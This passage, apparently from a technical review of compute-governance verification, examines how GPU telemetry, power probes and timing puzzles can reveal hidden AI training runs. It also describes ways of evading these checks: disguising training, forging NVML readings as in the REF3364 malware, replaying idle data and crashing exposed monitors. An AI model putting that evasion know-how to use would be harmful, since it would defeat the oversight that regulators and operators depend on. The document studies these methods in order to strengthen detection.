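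The windows behind these numbers come from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the 421 disguised runs, although Rahman and Tajdari present the numbers as the result for undisguised work. The classifier had also been trained on other runs with the same disguises.

In tests on ordinary work, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier made no errors on new runs of familiar workloads and averaged 97.6% accuracy on workloads they had left out of the fitting. A cloud provider should expect accuracy closer to 97.6% at best, because its customers keep bringing software that no classifier has been fitted to.

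Whoever uses the classifier can also choose the probability threshold for flagging a workload. A regulator looking for forbidden training might set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider that wants to keep its customers would probably set a higher one.

### Unfamiliar chips

New GPU models come out every year or two, and building a new classifier for each one would be inconvenient. Rahman and Tajdari therefore left out one GPU model at a time, fitted the classifier to data from the other eight and tested it on the one left out. It was 100% accurate on eight of the nine models. For the B200, the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another.

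Accuracy on an unfamiliar chip was higher than the overall 98.2%, which is odd. This is probably because the researchers ran many of the same programs on several chips, so the classifier could have already seen the software running on a chip that was new to it. The test supports the narrower claim that changing only the NVIDIA hardware doesn't reduce accuracy much. Workloads would be harder to classify if both the chip and the software were new.

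Variety in the training data also matters. A classifier trained on one model of data-center chip still scored above 90% on other data-center models, but one trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-center chips. Rahman and Tajdari did not test AMD's or Huawei's GPUs or Google's own AI chips, which have different counters.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both attacker and defender over five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing classifier detected it, and refitted the classifier with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. In the last round, the attacker knew the inner workings of the previous round's classifier.

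The table gives the detection rates. "No disguises" refers to a classifier fitted only to ordinary work. The "unseen" column is the fairest test of how well a classifier would detect a disguise nobody has thought of yet, because the classifier had examples of other disguises but none from the family being tested.

| Round | Families | No disguises | Previous round's classifier | Refitted, disguise seen | Refitted, disguise unseen |
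|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6–96% | – | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 6 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 2 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 3 | 19–100% | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, classifier known | 2 | – | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on workloads from honest users is not enough, since it missed one disguise every time. Refitting greatly improved detection. The average detection rate for unseen disguises was 95.2% across the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the last round included.

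These averages give every family equal weight, as if evaders picked their disguise at random. A serious evader would look for the disguise that works best, so the lowest figures matter more. These are 59% for attackers without knowledge of the classifier and 43% for those with it.

Rahman and Tajdari compare the last round to a developer breaking into a government agency and stealing its classifier. A developer wouldn't need to steal theirs, because they have released it so that others can try to defeat it. If anyone used it unchanged, evaders could practice on the public copy. A regulator would need to refit it with secret examples.

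The 43% could be a share of 30-second windows or of whole runs, because the paper describes its disguise results in terms of runs but its main accuracy figure in terms of windows. If it is the share of windows, a monitor that watched a disguised run for a day would flag nearly half its windows, against about 3% for harmless work, and would be unlikely to miss it. The monitor could still confuse the run with some unusual harmless job that triggers many false alarms. If it is the share of whole runs, more than half of them would escape detection.

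Training on several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it in each of the four unseen families, which is encouraging because every large model needs many GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari credit the high detection rate partly to traffic on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. But none of their nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier can only have picked up indirect effects, such as dips in power draw while the chips exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many nodes to be just as recognizable because it involves even more communication, but they didn't test either that or attackers who write their own low-level GPU code.

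Comparing a chip's telemetry with an outside power meter may also help detect disguised training. For 49 runs on a desktop computer, a smart plug recorded the power draw of the whole machine. Everything except the GPU drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during several kinds of disguised training. Someone with both readings could therefore look for power use that the chip's counters don't explain, although the gap might be harder to spot in a server with eight much more powerful GPUs.

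Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguises would be uneconomic for the largest training runs. They may be right, but they have not measured how much the best disguises slow training, which they leave to future work. A 20% slowdown would hardly deter a determined developer, though a tenfold one probably would.

### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that training has a physical signature that cannot be hidden. In a forward pass, a model with N weights does roughly 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training needs about 6N operations per token, compared with 2N for inference. For the same number of tokens, training therefore uses about three times as much energy.

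The difficulty is that NVML reports power and doesn't count tokens. The two are related as follows:

power (watts) = energy per token (joules) × tokens per second

Suppose a chip draws 700 watts while training on 1,000 tokens a second, so it uses 0.7 joules per token. If it works equally efficiently in inference, it can process 3,000 prompt tokens a second at about 0.23 joules each while still drawing 700 watts.

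Even an observer who could count tokens would have trouble telling training from inference by energy per token, because the efficiency of inference varies so much. Suppose that training needs three times as much arithmetic per token as decode, and that training achieves 40% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed while decode for a few users achieves only 5%. Each token then takes 3 ÷ 0.40 = 7.5 units of chip time in training and 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 in decode. Decode draws less power while it waits for memory, but it could still use more energy per token than training.

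Rahman and Tajdari's own measurements point the same way. They compared workloads by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. In a standard model of chip performance called the roofline, this number determines whether the arithmetic units or the memory hold a job back:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

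Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 inference and other forward-pass-only setups on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) produced readings within the range for training. Prefill for language models matched training almost exactly, while decode stayed outside the training range. They conclude that a classifier needs to use how the readings change over time.

In the Microsoft cloud data they cite, inference does draw less power than training on the whole, so power is a useful clue, but it is physically possible for an evader to change it. Over a window of fixed length, energy is average power multiplied by time, so an "energy" feature adds no information beyond average power. In the two-stage version of the classifier, the forest that separates training from inference doesn't use average power.

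The argument works better for setting an upper limit on how much training someone could have done. An H100 that draws 700 watts and does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ joules, or 49 gigawatt-hours, for the chips alone. If an operator's H100s used only 5 gigawatt-hours in a year, they can't have completed such a run at close to that efficiency. Disguising the run wouldn't change this, because any extra computation done to look harmless also uses energy. But like the estimate from billing records, this is only an upper limit, because 49 gigawatt-hours of inference would produce the same meter reading.

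### More detailed counters at a much higher cost

NVIDIA also makes Nsight Compute, which programmers use to examine each small program (kernel) that runs on a GPU. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses its counters to check what model a GPU is running. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave uses 24 counters and identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93% accuracy, but adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time. A one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes, so no cloud provider could run Wave continuously.

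The accuracy figures are not comparable with the 98.2% for NVML, since telling one kind of inference from another is a different and probably harder task. Judging by its code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, the project's main purpose seems to be testing whether a model is as large as somebody claims. One use is to check that a cloud service isn't quietly running a smaller, cheaper model than the one its customers pay for. Large models have to load more data and do more arithmetic for each token, so the counter readings limit which model sizes are possible. The software searches for a model below the claimed minimum size that would fit the readings. If it finds one, the claim is in doubt.

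The tests set the claimed minimum at 0.75 or 1.25 times the model's real size. At 0.75 the software should find no model below that minimum that fits, and at 1.25 it should find one. Similar tests cover a claimed maximum, which could matter under a rule that bans models above a certain size, and include attempts to make a model look smaller than it is. The repository provides data for the RTX 4090, RTX 5080 and H100.

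A coarse counter like utilization or power can't give a model's size in this way, so an inspector could use Wave for occasional spot checks while the NVML classifier runs all the time. Wave's enormous overhead would matter less in a spot check, because the minimum-size test needs only two generated tokens. However, the operator would have to allow the profiling tool on the machine, and the method wouldn't work on an H100 in full confidential mode, which switches off the performance counters.

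## When a chip's own readings are false

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works only if the NVML readings are genuine. The disguises in their experiment changed what the GPU was doing, and the counters recorded those changes correctly. Someone with enough control over a server could instead leave the workload alone and falsify the readings, which is easier. Criminals did this in October 2026 to hide cryptomining.

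### The path of a reading

A power reading starts with sensors on the GPU's circuit board that measure the current and voltage going to the chip. The GPU's firmware (its built-in software) converts these measurements into watts and averages them. The driver, the part of the server's operating system that communicates with the GPU, fetches the result, and NVML passes it to any program that requests it. A collecting program then sends it over the network to a database, and staff see it plotted on a dashboard.

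Different people can change the number at each stage.

| Stage | Who could falsify the reading there |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Someone who can open the server and alter the circuit board |
| Firmware | NVIDIA, or someone who gets around its signature check |
| Driver and NVML | Anyone with administrator rights on the server |
| Collecting program | Anyone with administrator rights on the server |
| Network | Anyone along the route, if the traffic is unencrypted |
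| Database and dashboard | The monitoring team, or anyone with its passwords |

Falsification is easiest in the middle rows, where it takes only software. Sensors are harder to tamper with, though hobbyists do alter gaming cards so that they under-report their power draw and run faster than the maker allows.

On many servers, the management controller can also read the GPU's power draw and temperature over separate wiring, without using the driver or NVML. A fake library on the server doesn't affect this second route, but fake firmware would affect both.

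An ordinary tenant who runs jobs on a shared cluster controls only their own programs, so they can disguise their work but can't change what NVML reports to the administrators. An operator or an intruder with administrator rights can change those readings. So can a cloud customer whose virtual machine has a whole GPU to itself, because the driver and NVML then run inside that machine.

### REF3364

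Elastic Security Labs, a software company's research team, calls the group behind the mining operation REF3364. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes the intrusion, based on Elastic's report. The group got in through an exposed part of Ray, a program that distributes computing jobs across machines. It listed the GPUs by running NVIDIA's standard status command through Ray, and sent the list to an outside server. After gaining administrator rights, it installed mining software, a rootkit (a program that hides other programs and files from the operating system's tools) and an altered version of NVML.

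Staff who checked the GPUs with NVIDIA's usual tools would have seen 0% utilization, a temperature between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius and a power draw between 100 and 200 watts, none of which suggests a busy chip. An alarm for GPUs working without a booking would not have gone off, and a classifier that reads NVML would have received only false data.

Gangwal and colleagues expected miners to avoid disguising their work because disguises use up computing power, but falsifying the readings uses almost none. The same method could hide a training run or a stolen model just as easily.

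The forgery was fairly crude, however. According to The Hacker News, the temperature and power values were random numbers within those ranges. A real GPU takes time to warm up and cool down, so its temperature changes little from one second to the next. If the altered library picked a new number for each reading, the reported temperature would have jumped by several degrees from second to second, and its autocorrelation would have been near zero. Many idle data-center GPUs also draw less than 100 watts, so 180 watts at 0% utilization should look odd. A more careful forger could avoid both problems by recording an idle chip's readings and replaying them.

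Zero utilization would also have been suspicious on any machine running a legitimate job, so a miner is much easier to hide on an idle machine with no bookings. A customer whose program was making progress while the GPUs appeared idle would know that something was wrong, and might also notice the program running slowly because the miner was using part of the chip.

The intruders also left evidence outside the GPU readings. They submitted jobs through Ray that no staff member had requested, added a login key to an account and changed the server's startup files. They controlled the miners over Tor, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom. The Hacker News reports that the rootkit hid network connections from tools on the server, but it couldn't hide them from a separate firewall. Staff who trusted the GPU dashboard would have had little reason to look at any of this.

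### Monitoring tools open to the internet

Outsiders can also disrupt monitoring without falsifying any readings. DCGM Exporter, the tool that publishes DCGM's readings for other software to collect, had a flaw that let them shut it down. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava, a cybersecurity company, found more than 2,000 servers on which anyone on the internet could reach this tool. In four scans between March and May 2026, these servers listed over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organizations. About 44% of the GPUs were in the United States.

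None of the servers required a password. A visitor could see each GPU's model and unique identifier, how heavily it was being used and whether it had errors. An intruder could use this information to find idle machines and run a program on them unnoticed. The servers also sent their readings unencrypted, so someone on the route between a server and its database could have altered them without accessing the server.

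About a quarter of the exposed servers also had debugging pages open. An outsider could send many requests to these pages at once to exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it, which would leave staff unable to see what the GPUs were doing. Lava's researchers first suspected that operators had configured the tool badly, but found the same behavior in NVIDIA's official version. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and published a security bulletin in July 2026. It has also released a fix, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*.

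A fix helps only if someone installs it, and it isn't always clear who is responsible for doing so. Voltage Park, a GPU cloud provider, had 71 exposed DCGM Exporter hosts on its infrastructure. It told the researchers that customers had set up all of them, and its security team had to contact those customers.

A crashed monitor is easier to notice than a false reading if staff treat missing data as a reason to investigate. Many alarms go off only when a reading crosses a limit, so they won't go off when a monitor crashes and stops sending readings. But monitoring programs also crash for innocent reasons, so a gap of a few minutes is weak evidence of an attack. A gap that coincides with a rise in the rack's power draw deserves more attention.

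### Signed readings

Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions for trusting telemetry from an operator who might lie. The chip must sign its readings, the path from the chip to the monitor must be protected, and the monitor must start from verified software.

To sign a reading, the GPU would combine it with a secret key stored in the chip and produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key. If someone changed 650 watts to 150 on the way to the dashboard, the code would no longer match. The signed message would also need to include the time or a fresh random number from the verifier. Otherwise the operator could record signed readings while the GPU was idle and send them again during a secret training run.

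A protected path matters because an operator who can't change a signed reading can still discard it. The verifier therefore needs to receive readings at fixed intervals and know which chips should be sending them. With verified startup, the computer checks the monitoring program against an approved version before running it, so that an intruder can't replace it with one that always reports idle chips. The check has to cover everything that loads before the program, since REF3364 hid its rootkit among the files that the server loads before its main operating system.

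NVIDIA's attestation, a signed configuration check, lets a verifier confirm that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but the signature doesn't cover the power and utilization readings that the driver later passes to NVML. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* states that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use, and that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

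Signed readings would probably have stopped a forgery like REF3364's, because the group changed the numbers after they had left the chip. They would be less reliable against an operator that owns the building and has months to work on the hardware. The same paper notes that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel and AMD processors, and have broken NVIDIA's confidential computing at low cost. NVIDIA says its design isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. A signature also can't correct a bad sensor, so if someone has altered the circuit board to under-report power, the chip will sign the wrong number.

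### Testing a chip by giving it work

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* proposes another approach, which does not use the counters. A verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. A GPU that is secretly running other work has less spare capacity, so its answer should be late.

One type of puzzle asks the GPU to find an input x for which H(x) < target. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without calculating it. The GPU can only try one input after another, while the verifier can check an answer with a single calculation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the GPU makes R attempts a second, then

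average solving time = 1 / (p × R)

Suppose p is 1 in 50,000 and an idle GPU makes 5,000 attempts a second. It will take ten seconds on average to succeed. If a hidden job takes up half the chip, R falls to 2,500 and the average rises to 20 seconds.

A single slow answer means little, because the search depends so much on luck that the spread of solving times is as large as their average. The verifier repeats the test, subtracts the network delay and compares the average time with a limit. After 25 rounds, the typical error in the measured average falls to a fifth of that average, which is enough to tell 10 seconds from 20. A hidden job that uses only a tenth of the chip would raise the average to about 11 seconds, and detecting it would take about 400 rounds, or more than an hour of continuous puzzles.

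Large matrix multiplications give steadier results, since they always take the same number of operations. They also use the same part of the chip as language models, which do over 90% of their arithmetic in matrix multiplications. A hidden training job would have to compete with the puzzle for that part of the chip. A third puzzle is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding chips doesn't speed up the chain, so it can show whether the GPU kept working without interruption.

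An operator could try to cheat by pausing the hidden job whenever a puzzle arrives. The memory test makes this harder because it requires the GPU to keep the puzzle's data in its own memory. An H100 can read its 80 gigabytes in about 0.024 seconds. To make room for a puzzle of that size, the operator would have to move the training job's data to the host computer, which takes at least 1.25 seconds over PCIe, so a strict deadline would expose the delay.

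The researchers tested their puzzles alongside realistic work, including language-model inference, and concluded that changes in timing and memory delay reveal meaningful patterns of use. They describe the results as rough indicators and don't claim that the method would defeat a determined cheat. The operator could, for example, keep one idle GPU in the same building to answer puzzles on behalf of a busy one. A chip the verifier doesn't know about receives no puzzles. Constant testing also takes power and computing time from legitimate work, so it suits chips that are supposed to be idle better than chips a customer is paying for. A late answer shows only that the chip was busy, and the work could be anything from training to video rendering.

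### Comparing chips with their rack

Most data centers can do a cheaper check with equipment they already have. Every watt a GPU uses has to come through the rack's power supply, whatever NVML reports. Staff can therefore calculate

unexplained power = rack power − reported GPU power − usual power of everything else

"Everything else" includes processors, fans and network equipment. Staff can estimate its power draw by recording the rack's power during normal work, or by running a known job and checking that the chip and rack readings rise together. A meter that always reads somewhat high, like those in Meta's racks, is still usable because the baseline contains the same error.

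Suppose a rack holds 36 GPUs, in line with Meta's planning figures, and each draws 700 watts while reporting an average of 150. The unexplained power is 36 × 550 watts, or about 20 kilowatts. Meta's electrical panels allow roughly 49 kilowatts per rack, so the gap would be obvious. If only one GPU misreports, the gap is 550 watts, about 1% of the rack's capacity, and a change in fan speed or processor load could easily account for it. Measuring each server separately would make one hidden GPU easier to find. The comparison needs only averages over a few minutes, so it works even when logging is too slow to show a training cadence.

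Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, which gives staff another measurement. In a water-cooled rack,

heat (kilowatts) ≈ 4.2 × water flow (liters per second) × temperature rise (°C)

At a flow of one liter per second, an extra 20 kilowatts would make the water leave the rack almost five degrees warmer than expected. In an air-cooled hall, the exhaust air would also be warmer, but it mixes with air from neighboring racks, so the estimate of the extra power is less precise.

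The main obstacle is organizational, because facility technicians have the rack readings and cluster administrators have the chip readings. Somebody has to compare the two and set an alarm for discrepancies. This should work well against an intruder like REF3364, since administrator rights on a GPU server don't normally include access to the building's power meters. But an operator that wants to deceive a regulator controls both sets of readings and can make them agree, so the regulator would need its own meter.

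## Measuring a chip's current with an outside probe

A regulator who trusts neither the chip's readings nor the building's could attach a sensor to the cable that powers the GPU. Software on the server can't alter the readings of a separate sensor. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether the current in that cable reveals what type of work a GPU is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the current matches the work the operator has declared. Both used the same type of probe on NVIDIA's H200 NVL GPU.

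### How the probe works

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of finely wound wire that a technician wraps around the supply cable without cutting it. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field. When the current changes, so does the field, and this produces a small voltage in the coil:

voltage = M × change in current per second

M is a constant that depends on the coil's dimensions. A circuit adds up the voltage over time to recover the shape of the current, and a digitizer records the result. According to Micsig's *Rogowski AC Current Probe* (2024), the manufacturer's guide to this series of probes, the coil is 1.6 millimeters thick and the probe is typically accurate to 1%.

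A steady current produces no voltage in this probe, which responds properly only to changes faster than about 34 cycles per second. It therefore can't measure a GPU's average power, or directly record the slow rise and fall of a half-second training step. But the current also has a fast ripple whose strength varies with the chip's activity. Both studies divided their recordings into two-millisecond frames and calculated the ripple's strength in each. The resulting curve, called the envelope, follows the training steps even though the probe filters out the slow changes.

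### Why the weight update leaves a dip

During the forward and backward passes, a GPU mostly multiplies large matrices. It uses each number it fetches from memory many times, which keeps its arithmetic units busy and the envelope fairly flat. The weight update involves far less arithmetic. The GPU fetches each weight with its gradient and usually two running averages, does a few simple calculations, and writes the results back. The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for memory, so the ripple weakens and the envelope dips.

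A rough calculation shows how short the dip is. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and the GPU stores every number in two bytes. It reads four numbers and writes three for each weight, which is 14 bytes, or 112 gigabytes in total. An H200 can move about 4.8 terabytes a second, so the update takes about 23 milliseconds. If each step processes 4,096 tokens, the two passes require

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 4,096 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ operations

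and take about half a second at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The update therefore takes up less than a twentieth of the step. NVML refreshes its power reading about ten times a second and would miss most of these dips, whereas the envelope has about 11 frames in each one.

Inference doesn't change the weights, so it has no such dip. The signal also dips when a GPU briefly runs out of work, but Gargiulo and Kulp could tell these idle periods from weight updates by frequency. In their recordings, most of the signal during an update was at low frequencies, while an idle chip produced mainly high-frequency noise.

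### Telling training from other work

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces at 10 MHz (about 10 million readings a second). Of these, 680 came from 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each recorded ten times during inference and ten times during each of three ordinary kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, random-number generation and an idle chip.

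Their classifier has the same two-stage design as Rahman and Tajdari's proposed NVML classifier. It uses 30 features. Of these, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and the other eight describe its envelope, including how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet. None depends on the signal's absolute strength.

When Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on language models it had not been fitted to, it put 97% of traces in the right category, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". The classifier also worked with much slower recording, because almost all the signal was below 20 kHz. Accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 readings a second, so a cheaper digitizer would probably be enough.

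All of the inference traces came from prefill (reading the prompt) and none from decode (writing the answer). This made the test harder in one way, because prefill resembles training. But a commercial chatbot service does a lot of decoding, so the 97% figure doesn't show how accurate the classifier would be there.

### Detection and cost when training is disguised

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. They fitted the classifier to examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each disguise had been tested. It detected at least 99% of traces for three of the four disguises, but only between 48 and 88% for the other.

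To catch more of these, they added a rule that looks for a single weight update anywhere in the trace. It measures

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the envelope ÷ median of the envelope)

The depth is close to 0 when the envelope is flat. Traces with the hardest disguise had a median depth of about 0.68. This is well above the rule's cut-off, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 across different versions of the classifier. The rule also requires more than half of the signal in the dip to be below 10 kHz, which excludes most idle moments. The rule raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%.

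Gargiulo and Kulp set the cut-offs so that the rule added no false alarms in their recordings of undisguised work. When they set the cut-offs using some recordings and tested the rule on others, it did add false alarms. A monitor that uses the rule would therefore have better detection but more false alarms.

They also measured how much the disguises slow training, which Rahman and Tajdari had left to future work. On the four models they timed, the disguises reduced training throughput, measured in tokens per second, by 28 to 69%, making a run take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The disguise that was hardest to detect reduced throughput by 34 to 69%.

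A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept a run 1.4 times as long. Having to triple the time or the number of chips would deter it more, especially for a large run. These figures come from first attempts, though, and Gargiulo and Kulp don't present them as a full test against a determined opponent. Someone with more time and money might find a disguise that needs less extra time or fewer extra chips, or one that the dip rule misses.

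### Comparing the signal with declared work

Any classifier of this kind needs examples of training runs, and it may fail against a disguise that its makers didn't think of. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests an alternative. The operator runs its usual permitted workloads while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirms what is running and records measurements such as power draw. After that, the inspector checks only new measurements, and asks to see the code again if they differ from the recorded ones. A hidden job would then have to closely resemble the operator's declared work, which is harder than not looking like training.

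In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a version in which the verifier makes the recordings on its own similar hardware. This gives the operator less opportunity to tamper with them, but the measurements have to carry over from one chip to another.

Declarations also help a verifier estimate how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a verifier could not rule out even with a perfect power meter. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the clock speed and even the values being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. With power readings alone, the limit on hidden work on an A100 was 1.16 times the chip's maximum throughput in the declared format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster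 format. With the tightest restrictions, which included re-running the declared work under the same conditions, it fell to 0.059 times that maximum.

### Kimpson's one-class model

Kimpson tested Scher and Thiergart's idea on a single H200, recording 62 runs for a total of 23.4 hours at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time, all with one language model of 168 million weights. Other runs contained ordinary training, training under five kinds of disguise, and non-AI work.

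The detector is a one-class model, meaning that it learns from only one category, in this case declared work. Kimpson cut the declared recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's. The software then built 500 trees. Each tree repeatedly picks a feature and a cut-off at random and divides the windows into two groups, until most windows are alone. A window that resembles many others takes a lot of cuts to isolate, while an unusual one takes only a few. The standard score for this method, called an isolation forest, is

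score = 2^(−average number of cuts ÷ number expected for an ordinary window)

An ordinary window scores about 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as a window becomes easier to isolate. Once running, the monitor passes each new window through the same trees. Windows of hidden training should score high because few declared windows resemble them.

The reference recordings have two parts. The model learns from the first, called the fit, which contains just under an hour of decode, prefill and idle time. The second, called the threshold set, contains about half an hour of decode and idle time from another day. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the score that 5% of the windows in the threshold set exceeded.

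The monitor scores a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of the last five windows are above the threshold. The alarm ends after five windows in a row fall below it. If windows were independent and each had a 0.6% chance of a false flag, about two in a million sets of five windows would trigger a false alarm. But neighboring windows share four seconds of data, so one odd moment can affect several of them, which makes false alarms more likely than this estimate.

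### Detection and false alarms

The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows under each of the five disguises, although it had been fitted without any examples of training workloads. On new recordings of declared work, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson also ran the detector as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings that contained episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, hidden within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and Kimpson counted these as detected but left them out of the delay figure. All of the episodes used the same kind of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly the monitor would react to the other disguises.

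The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It spent 28 minutes on decode. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but the true rate during decode could still be as high as 6.3 an hour at the 95% confidence level. The day included no prefill. An administrator of a busy inference cluster therefore can't tell from this experiment how many false alarms to expect.

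For comparison, Kimpson fitted a classifier to labelled examples of training from the same GPU. It also caught all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of decode. The one-class model's main advantage is that it doesn't need those examples.

Classifiers fitted to another study's traces did worse. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published traces and applied them to three runs of hidden training. The version fitted only to undisguised work missed one run completely. The version also fitted to disguised work caught all three, but it labelled every window of declared prefill as training. Kimpson's rebuilt classifier was 91% accurate on the original traces, compared with 97% for the published one, so differences in equipment or processing may account for some of these errors.

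### Loud and silent failure

Kimpson's method depends on reference recordings that contain all of the declared work and nothing else. Inspectors may forget to record a workload, or an operator may secretly train a model during the recording. Kimpson distinguishes two ways the monitor can then fail. In a loud failure, it raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training without raising extra alarms on declared work, so it appears to be working normally.

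| Reference recordings | Hidden or ordinary training | Declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Only decode in both parts | Still flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Only decode in the fit, decode and idle in the threshold set | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
| About 5% training in the threshold set | The best-hidden run missed completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
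| About 7% training in the fit | Ordinary training of all the weights missed completely | No increase in flags | Silent |

The third row shows how an honest mistake can disable the monitor. The model had been fitted only on decode, so idle windows scored high. Because the threshold set included idle windows, the threshold was 0.786 instead of the 0.569 it would have been with decode alone. Hidden training then scored below the threshold. Including training windows in the threshold set has the same effect. If they are in the fitting data, the model instead learns to treat training as normal, so its score falls.

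A verifier can expose some silent failures with a positive control, which means running a known training workload and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training windows. The monitor in the third row flagged 0.17%, so one control run would have revealed the problem.

This control doesn't work for the fourth row. The monitor there still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, because that training scored well above even the raised threshold, but it missed the best-hidden run. Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to use controls that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training they are looking for does. In the fifth row, a control that trains all of the weights would expose the failure, but one that trains only a small add-on to the model would not, because the monitor still flagged that kind of training every time.

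Even with controls, inspectors need a recording they can trust. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first confirm that the template is a real warhead. For a GPU, they would need to watch the recording being made closely enough to be sure that the operator isn't training anything at the same time.

They would also need to record on several days. Over five days, the full model flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first window of a run. But references that Kimpson built from about four minutes of a single run flagged, on average, 29% of decode windows from other days. They also flagged 11% of the rest of their own run, so some of the errors came from having so little data. Results for idle windows also varied between days, with the full model flagging 0.1% one day and 9% the next.

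### What an alarm means

An alarm from the one-class model means that the GPU did something unlike the declared work, not necessarily that it was training. Ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so a higher score doesn't make training more likely. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. A customer who ran a physics simulation without declaring it would trigger the same alarm as one secretly training a model.

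Some of Kimpson's runs carried out training steps but discarded every update, so the model ended unchanged. The monitor also flagged every window of these runs. An alarm is therefore not proof that anyone has trained a model.

The margin between declared and undeclared work was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, which overlaps slightly with the range for other work, but only because of the first window of each decode run. The lowest score in the best-hidden run was 0.658, just 0.017 above the upper end of Kimpson's uncertainty range for the threshold (0.641). A little more variation in declared work could close that gap, and an operator that serves many models to many users would have far more variation than this experiment did. Every declared workload would also need its own reference recordings.

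### From one card to a data center

Neither study included a job spread across several GPUs. In large training runs, chips also draw less current while they wait for each other, which could hide the dip from the weight update or produce similar dips. A step in a large run may also take several seconds, so many five-second windows would not contain a complete one, and Kimpson excluded such windows from the detection rates. The 168-million-weight model is tiny by current standards. Kimpson did not test the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, and nobody adapted the tested disguises to defeat this particular monitor.

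The measuring equipment had weaknesses too. Kimpson's probe missed the current that reaches the GPU through its slot in the server rather than through the cable. The digitizer had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record properly, so they showed up as false low-frequency signals. These signals hardly affected the training recordings, but they may have dominated the idle recordings, which helped to set the threshold.

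Micsig says users should switch off the circuit before connecting a probe, so a technician would need to shut down the server and open it. At a cloud provider this would interrupt a customer's work, and a landlord would need permission from the tenant who owns the machine. The H200 NVL is a plug-in card with its own supply cable to clamp, but many data-center GPUs are mounted on a shared board and have no separate cable. Baker and colleagues note that measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning the server to put a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

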